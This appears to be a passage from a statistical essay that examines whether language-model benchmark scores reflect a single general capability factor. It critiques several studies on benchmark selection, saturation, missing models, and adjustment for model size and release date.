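| Wide use | Specialised, visual and expensive agentic tasks | Larger |
| Automatic grading | Open-ended writing, long conversations, work that needs expert judgement | Larger |
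| Difficulty for current models | Basic skills that every model has | Smaller at first, larger later |
| Removal once saturated | Older and easier tasks | Larger among strong models |
| Deliberate variety | Near-copies of existing benchmarks | Smaller |

Widely used benchmarks tend to be ones that many developers try to improve on together, and automatically graded benchmarks tend to have similar formats. Selecting for either should raise the correlations between scores. The effect of selecting for difficulty changes over time. If authors keep only the questions that today's best models miss, those models score near zero along with much weaker ones, so the benchmark correlates poorly with the rest. As later models improve, their scores on it spread out and start to follow the general ranking.

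Dropping a saturated benchmark raises the average correlation among the rest, because when every strong model scores between 95% and 97%, most of the remaining variation is noise. Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks that found nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be saturated.

Keeping old benchmarks without running new models on them also causes problems. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for models and people together. One of them, "Legacy QA", depends mainly on old question-answering tests. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so this axis may partly reflect which models were run on which tests.

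The post also shows that a single scale can depend on leaving tasks out. Most people do nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles and near chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. To fit people and models on one scale, the researchers had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy. Their four abilities are less certain, because only 6% of the score table is filled. Repeated runs also produced different abilities until the researchers added assumptions about how people and successive models should rank.

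Choosing more varied benchmarks could reduce the first component's share of variance even if the models stayed the same. Sha and Zhao advise maintainers to add a benchmark only if its correlation with every existing one is below 0.7. If every pair in a set of twelve benchmarks met this rule, the first component could explain at most (1 + 11 × 0.7)/12, or 72.5%, of the total variance, compared with 79.4% in Zhu's twelve benchmarks.

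Some evidence from less common tasks suggests that the standard battery exaggerates the factor. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks adapted from human cognitive testing. The first component held 39% of total variance, about half its share on popular leaderboards, and parallel analysis kept two dimensions. All but one of the tasks gave consistent scores, so noise is not the main reason for the lower share. But the models also differed from those in the leaderboard studies, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap.

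*AGC-Bench* (2026) is a counterexample. It scored 83 models in six domains of creative work, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. Dropping the story-writing domain barely changed that share. Each domain score combines several datasets, which would itself raise the correlations between domains, but a set of benchmarks can move away from mathematics and coding and still have a dominant factor.

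### Why stable rankings are not enough

A defender of capability indices can argue that all this matters little if the models end up in nearly the same order, and there is good evidence that they do. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) fitted a shared scale to 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, then added four extra copies of one benchmark at a time. With equal weights, configurations moved by fewer than two places on average. In a separate test on a fixed set of models, a scale built from ten well-known benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with benchmarks left out of the fit. Using the full pool raised this only to 0.84.

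Two rankings can agree overall even when similar models move many places. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 97% of pairs of models kept their order, but the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. When they kept all six benchmarks but drew the weights at random, a different model came first 38% of the time. An index can therefore reliably distinguish weak models from strong ones but still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

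Changing the tasks can change what the factor means even if the ranking of models hardly moves. Suppose the factor from one battery of tests measures model size plus coding skill, and the factor from another measures model size plus legal skill. Size has a variance of 19 across the models, each skill has a variance of 1, and all three are independent. The two factors correlate at 19/20, or 0.95, and if the scores are normally distributed, they put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. Among models of equal size, the factors don't correlate. A developer who improved only a model's coding would raise its score on the first factor and leave its score on the second unchanged.

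Lin and Lin note that a shared ordering can predict well when general ability dominates, even though it misses strengths in particular areas. Zhu looked for this missing information in four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, predicting each from factors extracted from the other eleven benchmarks. The four benchmarks formed no factor of their own, but using three factors instead of one lowered the mean squared error of the predictions by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1.

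The gain from using three factors instead of one is small, and it appeared with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Since the linear methods predicted best overall, the gain is still some evidence that one number doesn't capture all the useful information in the battery. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the missing information is not specific to economic work. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three in the battery, and notes that withholding all four at once would be a stronger test.

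## What happens when the models change and the tasks stay fixed

Sha and Zhao found that every pair of the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks correlated positively across all 4,576 models. Among the 188 models with public scores on every subtask, a group with a larger share of well-known models, six of the fifteen pairs correlated negatively. The rank correlation between MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, was 0.50 across all the models and −0.64 among the 188.

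Sha and Zhao attribute this reversal mostly to the mix of model sizes, but their figures don't fit that explanation well. After they adjusted for parameter count, the correlation was still 0.32 in the large table and −0.63 in the small one. Something else about the 188 models must matter, and Sha and Zhao also mention selection and training style. The correlation was positive in all seven other subsets they checked, including single model families and size bands. This is good evidence that changing the models can break a positive manifold, but weak evidence that it often does.

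Model size can also change which benchmarks rank models similarly. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, grouped benchmarks by this similarity. They analysed small and medium models separately because they expected size to dominate any ranking that mixed the two. The largest group had 24 benchmarks for the 52 models with under 10 billion parameters, and 34 for the 30 models with 10 to 20 billion. Knowledge tests grouped together only for the medium models, and reading comprehension tests only for the small ones. But the paper gives inconsistent counts of its benchmarks, so the largest group may be bigger for medium models partly because they were tested on more benchmarks.

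### Is the general factor shrinking?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, claims that the factor weakened as developers began to specialise. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 246 of the 546 possible scores were available, most of them from developers' own reports. Twenty-two models had scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH and HumanEval (coding). Krakauer divided these models into four periods according to how developers were building models at the time.

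The last column of the table, calculated from Krakauer's figures, gives the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation equal to the period's average.

| Period | Models | First component's share of total variance | Average correlation | 95% interval for one such correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 | Too few models |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
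| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 | −0.05 to 0.96 |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 | −0.91 to 0.98 |

An average of six correlations is somewhat more precise than a single one, but these intervals overlap so much that the decline could easily be due to chance. With only three or four models, even unrelated scores produce a large first component. On four benchmarks, that component would average about 72% of total variance with three models and roughly 60% with four, so the shares for the first and last periods are barely above what unrelated scores would produce.

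Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in the last period as a possible sign of a new factor, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. That figure is too high, because the eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4 and the first accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the rest. The reported second eigenvalues seem to be too large by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of models. Correcting for this lowers the last period's to about 1.41 and the first period's from 1.24 to 0.83, which is below Kaiser's threshold of 1.

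The comparison between the second and third periods is the most informative, because both have at least seven models. On five benchmarks (the same four plus the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond), the share falls from 92% to 77%. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain the drop, because there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. But the second period lasted thirteen months. Krakauer estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 percentage points a year, or about 37 points over the second period and 17 over the third.

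Range restriction could therefore account for the whole decline. In the earlier example of a common cause with variance $V$, the correlation between benchmarks is $V/(V+1)$. An average correlation of 0.90 corresponds to $V = 9$, and 0.73 corresponds to $V = 2.7$, so the standard deviation of the common cause would have to fall by 45%. That is plausible because the third period was less than half as long as the second. The average score on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the strongest models to outscore the rest. A real change is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain the data.

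The general factor still appeared within both periods. In each, the first eigenvalue was larger than almost any that Krakauer obtained by shuffling the scores (p = 0.0005 or lower), and no second eigenvalue came close to passing the same test. Since the third period covers only six months, pooling old and new models cannot be the only source of the factor.

### Adding and removing single models

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of total variance stayed above 90% throughout. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3% with all 22 models. These shares are higher than those within periods because the cumulative table always includes the weak early models, and the gap between them and the later ones keeps the correlations high.

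A statistical test that compares this sequence with shuffled versions of it found a significant turning point in early 2024 (p = 0.004). However, each value comes from nearly the same models as the one before, so the sequence moves smoothly whether or not the factor changes, and shuffling removes that smoothness. Krakauer mentions the overlap as a caveat, but it makes the p-value hard to rely on.

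Dropping one model at a time shows how much the component's direction depends on individual models. With four benchmarks, dropping any one model turned the component by at most 0.2 degrees. With five benchmarks and 19 models, the average turn was 1.9 degrees, and the largest was 5.6 degrees, from dropping DeepSeek V3. When models were added in order of release, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this rotation the most consequential result and describes it as a change in what general intelligence means for AI models.

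Such a rotation barely changes the models' scores on the first component. The first component has a variance of 4.50 and the second only 0.35, so models differ very little in the direction the first component turned. Even if it had turned all 6.4 degrees towards the second component, the models' scores before and after would correlate above 0.999.

Another argument for hidden specialisation comes from Krakauer, who removed the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average of all ten was −0.24, which Krakauer took as evidence that models trade one skill off against another. But removing the first component itself makes the remainders offset one another. If five benchmarks had equal loadings and nothing else in common, the remainders would correlate at exactly −1/4, so a single factor plus noise would produce about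 the same average.

Some pairs depart from that baseline. The remainders of MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and those of GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests two narrower groups of skills. The first group looks unstable because its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods, but that drop is uncertain because each period has seven models.

Removing a linear time trend from every benchmark lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks, and from 93% to 81% on four. Krakauer notes that the share within the third period is also 77%, and concludes that both figures measure the factor's present strength without the effect of time. If that were right, the second period's 92% would also be free of the trend, and the figure for all the models together should probably lie between 77% and 92%.

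### Larger tests of the same idea

The Open LLM Leaderboard has enough models to avoid Krakauer's sample-size problem. Sha and Zhao sorted its 4,576 models by average score and analysed them in overlapping windows of 500. Effective dimensionality, which is 1 when a single component accounts for all the variance, fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The initial fall persisted when they gave each benchmark the same variance in every window. They suggest that the strongest models are more varied because some developers concentrated on reasoning and others on knowledge or following instructions.

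This fits Krakauer's account of specialisation among the top models, but sorting models by their average score also lowers the correlations. Models in one window have similar averages, so a model that beats its neighbours on one benchmark will tend to lose to them on another. The effect is larger in windows where the averages are closer together. Sorting by a benchmark outside the six would be a better test. The windows also group models by strength rather than release date.

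Saturation can also look like a change in structure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. Its effective dimensionality fell by 28% as the AI agents submitted to it improved from solving 25% of the problems to solving 66%. When Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 problems whose variance had stayed about the same, the trend disappeared. The decline had come from problems that nearly every new agent could solve. The dominant component seemed to grow over time here, the opposite of Krakauer's finding, so the change has no general direction.

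### Agreement among closely ranked models

A buyer usually chooses between a few similar models, and benchmarks agree less about those. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues studied this in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. Their results stop at January 2024, so the models are now outdated. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

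Perlitz and colleagues compared random sets of models with sets of models ranked next to each other, such as third to seventh. The benchmarks agreed less about the adjacent models, and the difference was larger for smaller sets. They almost never put the top three models in the same order. Small sets also gave erratic results. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a set of conversations, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were included. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of quality, and also reporting agreement for closely ranked models.

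Agreement among neighbours may be low because the models have different strengths or because the benchmarks are too noisy to separate them. Perlitz and colleagues took the published scores as given and could not tell these explanations apart. They also warn that two benchmarks can agree without measuring the same thing, because strong models may be strong at many tasks.

A later analysis by Lin and Lin suggests that closely ranked models still keep some consistent order across benchmarks. They took pairs of recent models within three places of each other and predicted which would do better on a benchmark left out of the ranking. Across 209 comparisons, predictions from eight benchmarks were better than predictions from four. If close models differed only by noise, or by strengths unique to each benchmark, adding benchmarks should not have helped.

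The same range effect appears in the benchmark correlations that Epoch AI publishes, which have a median of 0.73. The set of models differs from one pair of benchmarks to the next. METR Time Horizons, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, so tests that cover a long period will correlate more strongly with each other. In a shorter account, Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which correlate highly even though current models differ on them.

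A factor analysis of such a table would probably give the highest loadings to the benchmarks that cover the longest period. These benchmarks would look like the purest measures of general capability because of which models were tested on them. Running every benchmark on the same models would remove this problem.

### Adding people to the table

People are an extreme case because their strengths differ so much from those of language models. The four-ability extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people without specialist training score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scores 94.6%. On some visual puzzles, people do better than the models.

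No single scale of difficulty can fit both patterns, whatever abilities we assign to the person and the model. On such a scale, a person or model whose ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty should score above 50% on it. If a person scores above 50% on the puzzles and below 50% on the science questions, that implies the science questions are harder, but a model's opposite results imply the puzzles are harder.

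The extended index, which uses four abilities instead of one, predicted left-out scores much better. Its placement of people is less certain, because six of its ten runs put the best models above the average person on abstract puzzles and the other four put them below. But the conflict over difficulty is present in the scores themselves. If only models were tested, both sets of tasks might fit one scale reasonably well, so a successful single index describes the models it was fitted to and may fail for test-takers with a different history.

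### Which models get scored

A complete score matrix includes only released models that have been tested on every benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a capability scale to track the price of AI services, finds that companies and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks than older models. The typical standard error of a model's estimated capability is 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 in the strongest fifth. Different benchmarks also cover such different sets of models that the correlations that remain after fitting the scale are too sparse for a factor analysis.

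Requiring a score on every benchmark excludes many models. In Zhu's data, 421 of the leaderboard's 548 model configurations had scores on enough benchmarks to keep, but only 96 had scores on all twelve. (Zhu also repeated the analysis with one row per base model.) In Krakauer's table, 19 of 39 models had all five core scores. Early models often lacked results on newer tests, and developers had stopped reporting results on some older tests for recent models.

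Requiring complete scores probably narrows the range of models and so makes the first factor smaller. This and the other effects on the factor described in this section are inferences, because nobody has published a table that includes the missing models.

Companies drop some models after private testing, before the public can see them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena using data from two million comparisons between models. They found 10 private variants from Google in early 2025, as well as the 27 from Meta mentioned earlier. The site didn't require companies to publish every variant's score. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

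"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a company can gain from choosing among variants of a model. Two identical copies of one Cohere model received Arena ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points or more, so chance could explain much of both gaps. A company that publishes the better result is partly selecting for luck. This should weaken the correlation between Arena ratings and other benchmarks, because the luck won't carry over to those benchmarks and some companies test many more variants than others.

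The correlations among other benchmarks could rise or fall as a result. According to Singh and colleagues, the final variants of a model often excel at different tasks, and choosing one usually involves a compromise. If companies release the variant with the highest total score, abilities will look more opposed than they are, though in the earlier calculation of release selection this effect was small when the variants were similar. If companies reject variants with an obvious weakness, the released models will be more balanced than the full set, and the first factor will be larger.

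Leaderboards can also stop testing models after release. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to users, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models made up 64% of those it dropped without notice. A retired model's rating is based on votes cast before newer models arrived, so including it in an analysis makes the scores less comparable. Excluding retired models leaves a narrower and more commercial set.

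Missing specialists could matter more than any of these. Suppose mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.8 among 90 general-purpose models, and we add ten specialists. Five are two standard deviations above average in coding and two below in mathematics, and the other five are the reverse. The correlation across all 100 models falls to 0.25. Krakauer's 39 models include no such specialists, since nearly all are the main general-purpose releases of a few large developers.

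Sha and Zhao offer some evidence from a more mixed population, the 153 models with BigCodeBench scores, which include several trained specifically to write code. The second component of the scores separates these from general-purpose models well, although it explains only 3.8% of the variance. Without the code models, that component would probably disappear or change meaning. So even within one subject, a secondary factor can depend on whether developers released specialized models and whether anyone tested them.

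Failed training runs rarely appear in public tables. A run that went wrong early might produce a model that is bad at everything, and including a few such models would strengthen the general factor. Including models that a late mistake had damaged in only one skill, such as instruction following, would weaken it. We don't know which kind of failure is more common, so we can't say how leaving out failed runs changes the factor.

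Companies also keep some of their strongest models for internal use. Adding these models would widen the range of scores on benchmarks with room for improvement and probably enlarge the first factor. It would change little on saturated benchmarks, where they would score about the same as the best public models. An internal model trained mainly for one purpose, such as AI research, could have the same effect as the specialists and make the factor smaller.

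## What remains after adjusting for model size and release date

A table that mixes small and large models, or old and new ones, tends to have a larger first factor than a table of similar models. Restricting the table to similar models discards data, so researchers can instead keep every model and subtract the part of each score that size or release date predicts. If one factor still dominates what remains, measured size or date can't be that factor's only source.

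### How the adjustment works

Suppose the five models in the invented table have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. The adjustment takes three steps:

1. Regress each benchmark on size. This means finding the straight line that best predicts the scores from the logarithm of the parameter count. Here each doubling of size adds 17 points in mathematics and 12 in coding.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The difference is the residual.
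3. Correlate the residuals and extract factors from them as before.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics: actual, predicted | Residual | Coding: actual, predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 20, 16 | +4 | 30, 16 | +14 |
| B | 2 billion | 30, 33 | −3 | 10, 28 | −18 |
| C | 4 billion | 50, 50 | 0 | 40, 40 | 0 |
| D | 8 billion | 60, 67 | −7 | 50, 52 | −2 |
| E | 16 billion | 90, 84 | +6 | 70, 64 | +6 |

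Model D has the second-highest score on both benchmarks but does slightly worse than expected for its size. After adjustment, the correlation between mathematics and coding falls from 0.90 to 0.64, and the correlation between mathematics and knowledge falls from 0.75 to −0.30. The adjusted table therefore no longer has a positive manifold, meaning that its correlations are not all positive.

The residuals vary much less than the scores because size explains 96% of the variance in mathematics and 72% in coding. Correlations don't show this difference because they rescale every variable to the same spread. Random benchmark error also makes up a larger share of the residuals than of the original scores, which weakens the adjusted correlations even if the models' real strengths remain correlated.

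The same steps work with release date. For example, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed a time trend and still found a dominant component.

### Adjusting 4,395 models for size

Kearns adjusted for size using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The subtasks are multiple-choice, so even a weak model gets some answers right by guessing. Rather than a straight line, Kearns therefore fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask.

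Subtracting the curves lowered the average rank correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and the number of factors that parallel analysis supported rose from five to six. By the earlier formula, an average correlation of 0.64 across 19 subtasks means that the first component has at least 66% of the total variance, and one of 0.48 means at least 51%. (These minimums apply to the rank correlations. The reported eigenvalues are slightly too small to come from the same matrix.)

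Most of the shared pattern therefore remained after the adjustment. If size were the only thing two subtasks had in common, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with size. Size explained at most 52% of the variance in any subtask, so it could account for a correlation of at most about 0.52 between two subtasks, but the average across all pairs was 0.64.

But parameter count is a rough measure of scale. Training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from), and Kearns adjusted only for parameters. In the earlier example, a common cause with variance $V$ gave a correlation of $V/(V+1)$. By that formula, a correlation of 0.64 corresponds to $V = 1.78$ and one of 0.48 to $V = 0.92$, so we estimate that the adjustment removed about 48% of the common cause's variance.

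This is close to what we would expect from a single common cause that parameter count measures imperfectly. In a factor analysis of the unadjusted scores, size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. The remaining 53% could come from more training data, better training methods, an ability that some developers are better at producing, or all of these.

### Why the dominant factor broke up

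The best-known result in the thesis comes from a different analysis, in which Kearns fitted four five-factor models, varying whether the scores were transformed and whether a term for AI model size was included.

| Scores | Size term | Largest factors, as shares of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | Not given |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

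The thesis concludes from the first and last rows that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale, and that including size shows it to be illusory. The third row undermines this conclusion, because transformed scores without a size term give almost the same split as transformed scores with one. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

The size term also doesn't subtract anything from the scores. It makes each factor depend on size:

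$$\text{factor} = w\log(\text{size}) + \text{remainder}$$

The factors therefore still reflect model size. In the model with both changes, size explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest factors. In the model with neither, it explains 47% of the variance in the dominant factor and 42% in the next one. The smaller factors could be called proxies for size about as accurately as the general factor could.

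Adding the size term improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, by about 3,300 points on the transformed scores. This is good evidence that size helps predict the factors, but the criterion would also improve if size increased a real general ability. Measures of absolute fit became slightly worse, possibly because the model lets size affect the subtasks only through the five factors, when it may also affect some subtasks directly.

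The transformation stretches the scale near the guessing rate and near 100%:

$$\log\frac{\text{score}-\text{guessing rate}}{1-\text{score}}$$

On a subtask with two options, the guessing rate is 50%. Going from 51% to 55% then counts about five times as much as going from 75% to 79%. With 250 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about three points, so the transformation can turn lucky guesses into large differences between weak models. That would weaken the correlations. (The thesis also rescales each subtask with constants from the size curves, but this can't affect correlations.)

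Noise alone wouldn't necessarily produce three sizeable factors. The transformation also changes which subtasks rise together along the scale, and a modest change in the correlations can produce very different rotated factors. The five factors may also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still exist above them. The split into 41%, 36% and 14% is weak evidence against a general factor.

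### Adjusting for release date

Developers of leading models often don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead, using the 96 model configurations with complete scores. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). Removing a linear date trend from each benchmark's scores lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

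The fall of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no fall or with one twice as large. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points before the analysis and reports that the result missed it. Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, taking the change from 72% to 41% as the effect of adjusting for scale. Zhu acknowledges the mistake but keeps the threshold.

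Both percentages come from extracting three factors, even though the retention rules support only one, because a single factor's share would be 100% before and after adjustment. The change in share therefore depends partly on how the method divides shared variance among factors that the data barely support.

The 74.5% seems to depend on this division. The three factors explain 10.45 of the 12 units of total variance, leaving 1.55 units unique to individual benchmarks. The first principal component has a variance of 9.53, of which no more than about 0.16 can be unique variance. If the first factor pointed in the direction of the greatest shared variance, it would account for at least 9.37 of the 10.45 shared units, or about 90%. But Zhu used maximum likelihood, which gives more weight to benchmarks with little unique variance, so the first factor can point in a different direction.

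Keeping one row per base model, which left 89 of the 96 rows, raised the share from 74.5% to 90.2% and increased the drop after date adjustment from 14.9 to 24.1 points. Seven near-duplicates are unlikely to hide that much of a general factor, but removing them could easily change the leading direction in the maximum-likelihood fit, which the paper notes is only weakly determined. The paper treats the analysis of all 96 configurations as the conservative one, but neither estimate of the drop is reliable enough to show how much of the factor is due to date.

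Results from a subsample of 58 models with known training compute add to the doubt. Adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3. Zhu suggests that the two variables overlap because later models also used more compute. Overlap would explain why adding compute makes little difference, but not why it makes the drop smaller. The smaller drop could be due to an unstable split between the factors.

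A firmer result is that parallel analysis still keeps one factor after adjusting for release date. Even when three factors are extracted from the adjusted scores, two of the three correlations between them are 0.67 and 0.72, so the factors have a lot in common. The four benchmarks of economic work all load mainly on the same factor, but a hard coding test and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers do too, so the factor doesn't isolate economic work.

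A dominant factor can remain after adjusting for release date even if date explains about half of that factor's variance. Here, a straight-line fit to date explains 48% of the common factor's variance, and the first component accounts for 79% of the total variance before adjustment. If the twelve benchmarks were all equally correlated, removing that 48% would lower the first component's share only to about 67%.

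Transforming the scores raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8% in this study, the opposite of its effect in Kearns. Using ranks raised the share to 94.5%. Several of the twelve benchmarks have scores bunched near zero, and stretching that part of the scale may reveal differences between models that match their scores on the other benchmarks. In the puzzle data, many models may be close to guessing, in which case the transformation mostly magnifies noise. The analyses also extract different numbers of factors, so the two results don't show that transforming scores generally strengthens or weakens a general factor.

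### Predicting one benchmark from the others

A prediction test avoids having to decide how many factors are real. In the test mentioned earlier, three factors predicted the four benchmarks of economic work slightly better than a single index did, but only under linear methods. Zhu carried it out in four steps:

1. Hide one of the four benchmarks and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
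2. Using four of the groups, extract three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fit a formula that predicts the hidden benchmark from them.
3. Predict the hidden scores in the fifth group, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
4. Compare the errors with those from using a single index, the plain average of the eleven benchmarks.

Re-extracting the factors each time matters because otherwise the models being predicted would help determine the factors used to predict them.

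With ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of the coefficients, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The methods with which the average did better use decision trees, which sort models into groups and predict the mean of each group. Decision trees have difficulty learning a weighted sum of three factors from fewer than 80 models, so these results are weak evidence against several dimensions.

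The advantage under linear methods isn't clear evidence for several abilities either. A plain average weights every benchmark equally. Even if there were only one ability, some benchmarks would measure it more precisely than others, and a regression on three factors could give those more weight.

Using the first factor alone might have distinguished between these explanations, but that factor accounted for only 11% of the variance. The formula for the factor scores roughly removes what each factor shares with the other two, so the scores measure general ability poorly. The 11% is therefore not evidence against a general factor.

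In the same test, release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variance in the hidden benchmarks, while the plain average explained 77%. The benchmarks therefore share some information beyond date and size, but it needn't be about general ability, because the predictions used unadjusted scores and the average included the other three economic benchmarks.

Kearns ran a similar test by hiding one puzzle subtask at a time, fitting on the lowest 80% of its scores and predicting the highest 20%. The mean squared error averaged 3.56 when predicting from size alone, 1.47 from five principal components of the other subtasks, and 1.16 from the factors in the model with a size term. The last two, which both use results on other subtasks, had far lower error than size alone, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64).

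### Is compute a confounder or a cause?

Whether an analyst should adjust for size at all depends on what compute does. A confounder is a third variable that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. If compute improves each skill separately, it confounds the relationship between the scores:

```
             ┌─→ mathematics score
compute ─────┼─→ coding score
             └─→ knowledge score
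```

Removing compute then removes a misleading source of correlation. But compute might instead produce a general ability that models use on every benchmark:

```
compute ────────┐                       ┌─→ mathematics score
                ├─→ general ability ────┼─→ coding score
other causes ───┘                       └─→ knowledge score
```

If compute contributes to differences in ability, adjusting for it removes part of the ability the analyst is trying to measure. If compute were the only cause of those differences, a perfect adjustment would remove the factor completely, even though the ability was real. Similarly, adjusting children's body measurements for nutrition would shrink the factor for overall size, but well-fed children would still be bigger.

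Adjusting for compute can give the same result under either diagram. Suppose each benchmark has a noise variance of 1. In the second diagram, let general ability have a variance of 4, with 3 from compute and 1 from better training methods. Adjusting for compute then lowers the correlation between benchmarks from 0.8 to 0.5. Now suppose the first diagram is right and compute has a variance of 4, but the analyst measures it only roughly, so the adjustment removes only 3. The correlation again falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

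Ruan and colleagues favour the second interpretation, though with several capabilities. They assume that within each model family

$$\text{capability} \approx \theta_f\log(\text{compute})+\nu_f$$

where $\theta_f$ is how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into capability and $\nu_f$ is its starting level. Their close fits within families support the link to compute, but the first component would also rise with compute if compute improved many skills separately.

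*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes a shared trend before comparing test results. It studies models during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) and asks whether doing better on one unfamiliar test goes with doing better on another. Scores on both usually rise with performance on the familiar task, so the paper first regresses that performance out, calling the correlation it produces trivial and "arguably uninteresting". This makes sense for checking whether two tests agree beyond overall progress, but not for measuring how much the model has improved overall.

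Kearns combines both views. In the thesis, Kearns calls scale a design parameter and not a capability, but models size as an influence on five capabilities, much as in the second diagram. Kearns also warns that the statistical model can't support causal conclusions. The claim that the general factor is illusory depends on a causal assumption that can't be tested with the data.

I think the choice between the adjusted and unadjusted factors depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a model can do should include the benefits of its size, but a developer comparing training methods at a fixed budget should remove them. Zhu likewise says that adjusting for release date removes real progress, and suggests that a buyer choosing between current models should compare those released around the same time.

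### What a surviving factor leaves open

If a factor remains after adjustment, models that do better than expected for their measured size or release date on one benchmark tend to do so on others. An imperfect adjustment for scale could cause this pattern, as could many other differences between models.

Training data is the most obvious omission from an adjustment for parameter count. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) included both size and the number of training tokens in an analysis of 285 models and twelve benchmarks. They settled on four skills, each tied to one benchmark. Mathematics depended more on the number of tokens and common-sense reasoning more on size.

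A change that leaves total compute the same can therefore raise one skill and lower another. According to their estimates, doubling parameters from 8 billion to 16 billion while halving training data from 2 trillion tokens to 1 trillion would raise common-sense reasoning by about 0.37 units and lower mathematics by about 0.27. One unit is the standard deviation between model families of the same size and training length. Adjusting every benchmark for a single number such as total compute would leave this trade-off in the residuals and could make two real abilities look more opposed than they are.

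The effect of model size on scores may also change as training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) models the best scores attainable at each size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, allowing the effect of size to differ between earlier and later models. It finds that the limit on small models' scores depends on the task. A single curve per benchmark, fitted to models from several years, may adjust too much for size in one period and too little in another.

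After accounting for model size and training tokens, Cai and colleagues found that the remaining differences between model families correlated above 0.5 for three pairs of skills: logical reasoning with mathematics, logical reasoning with common sense, and common sense with instruction following. These correlations are stronger evidence of a shared source beyond scale than correlations adjusted only for parameter count. But many of the 170 families are related, because the study counts a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families. Separating out what related families inherit would require also adjusting for developer or base model.

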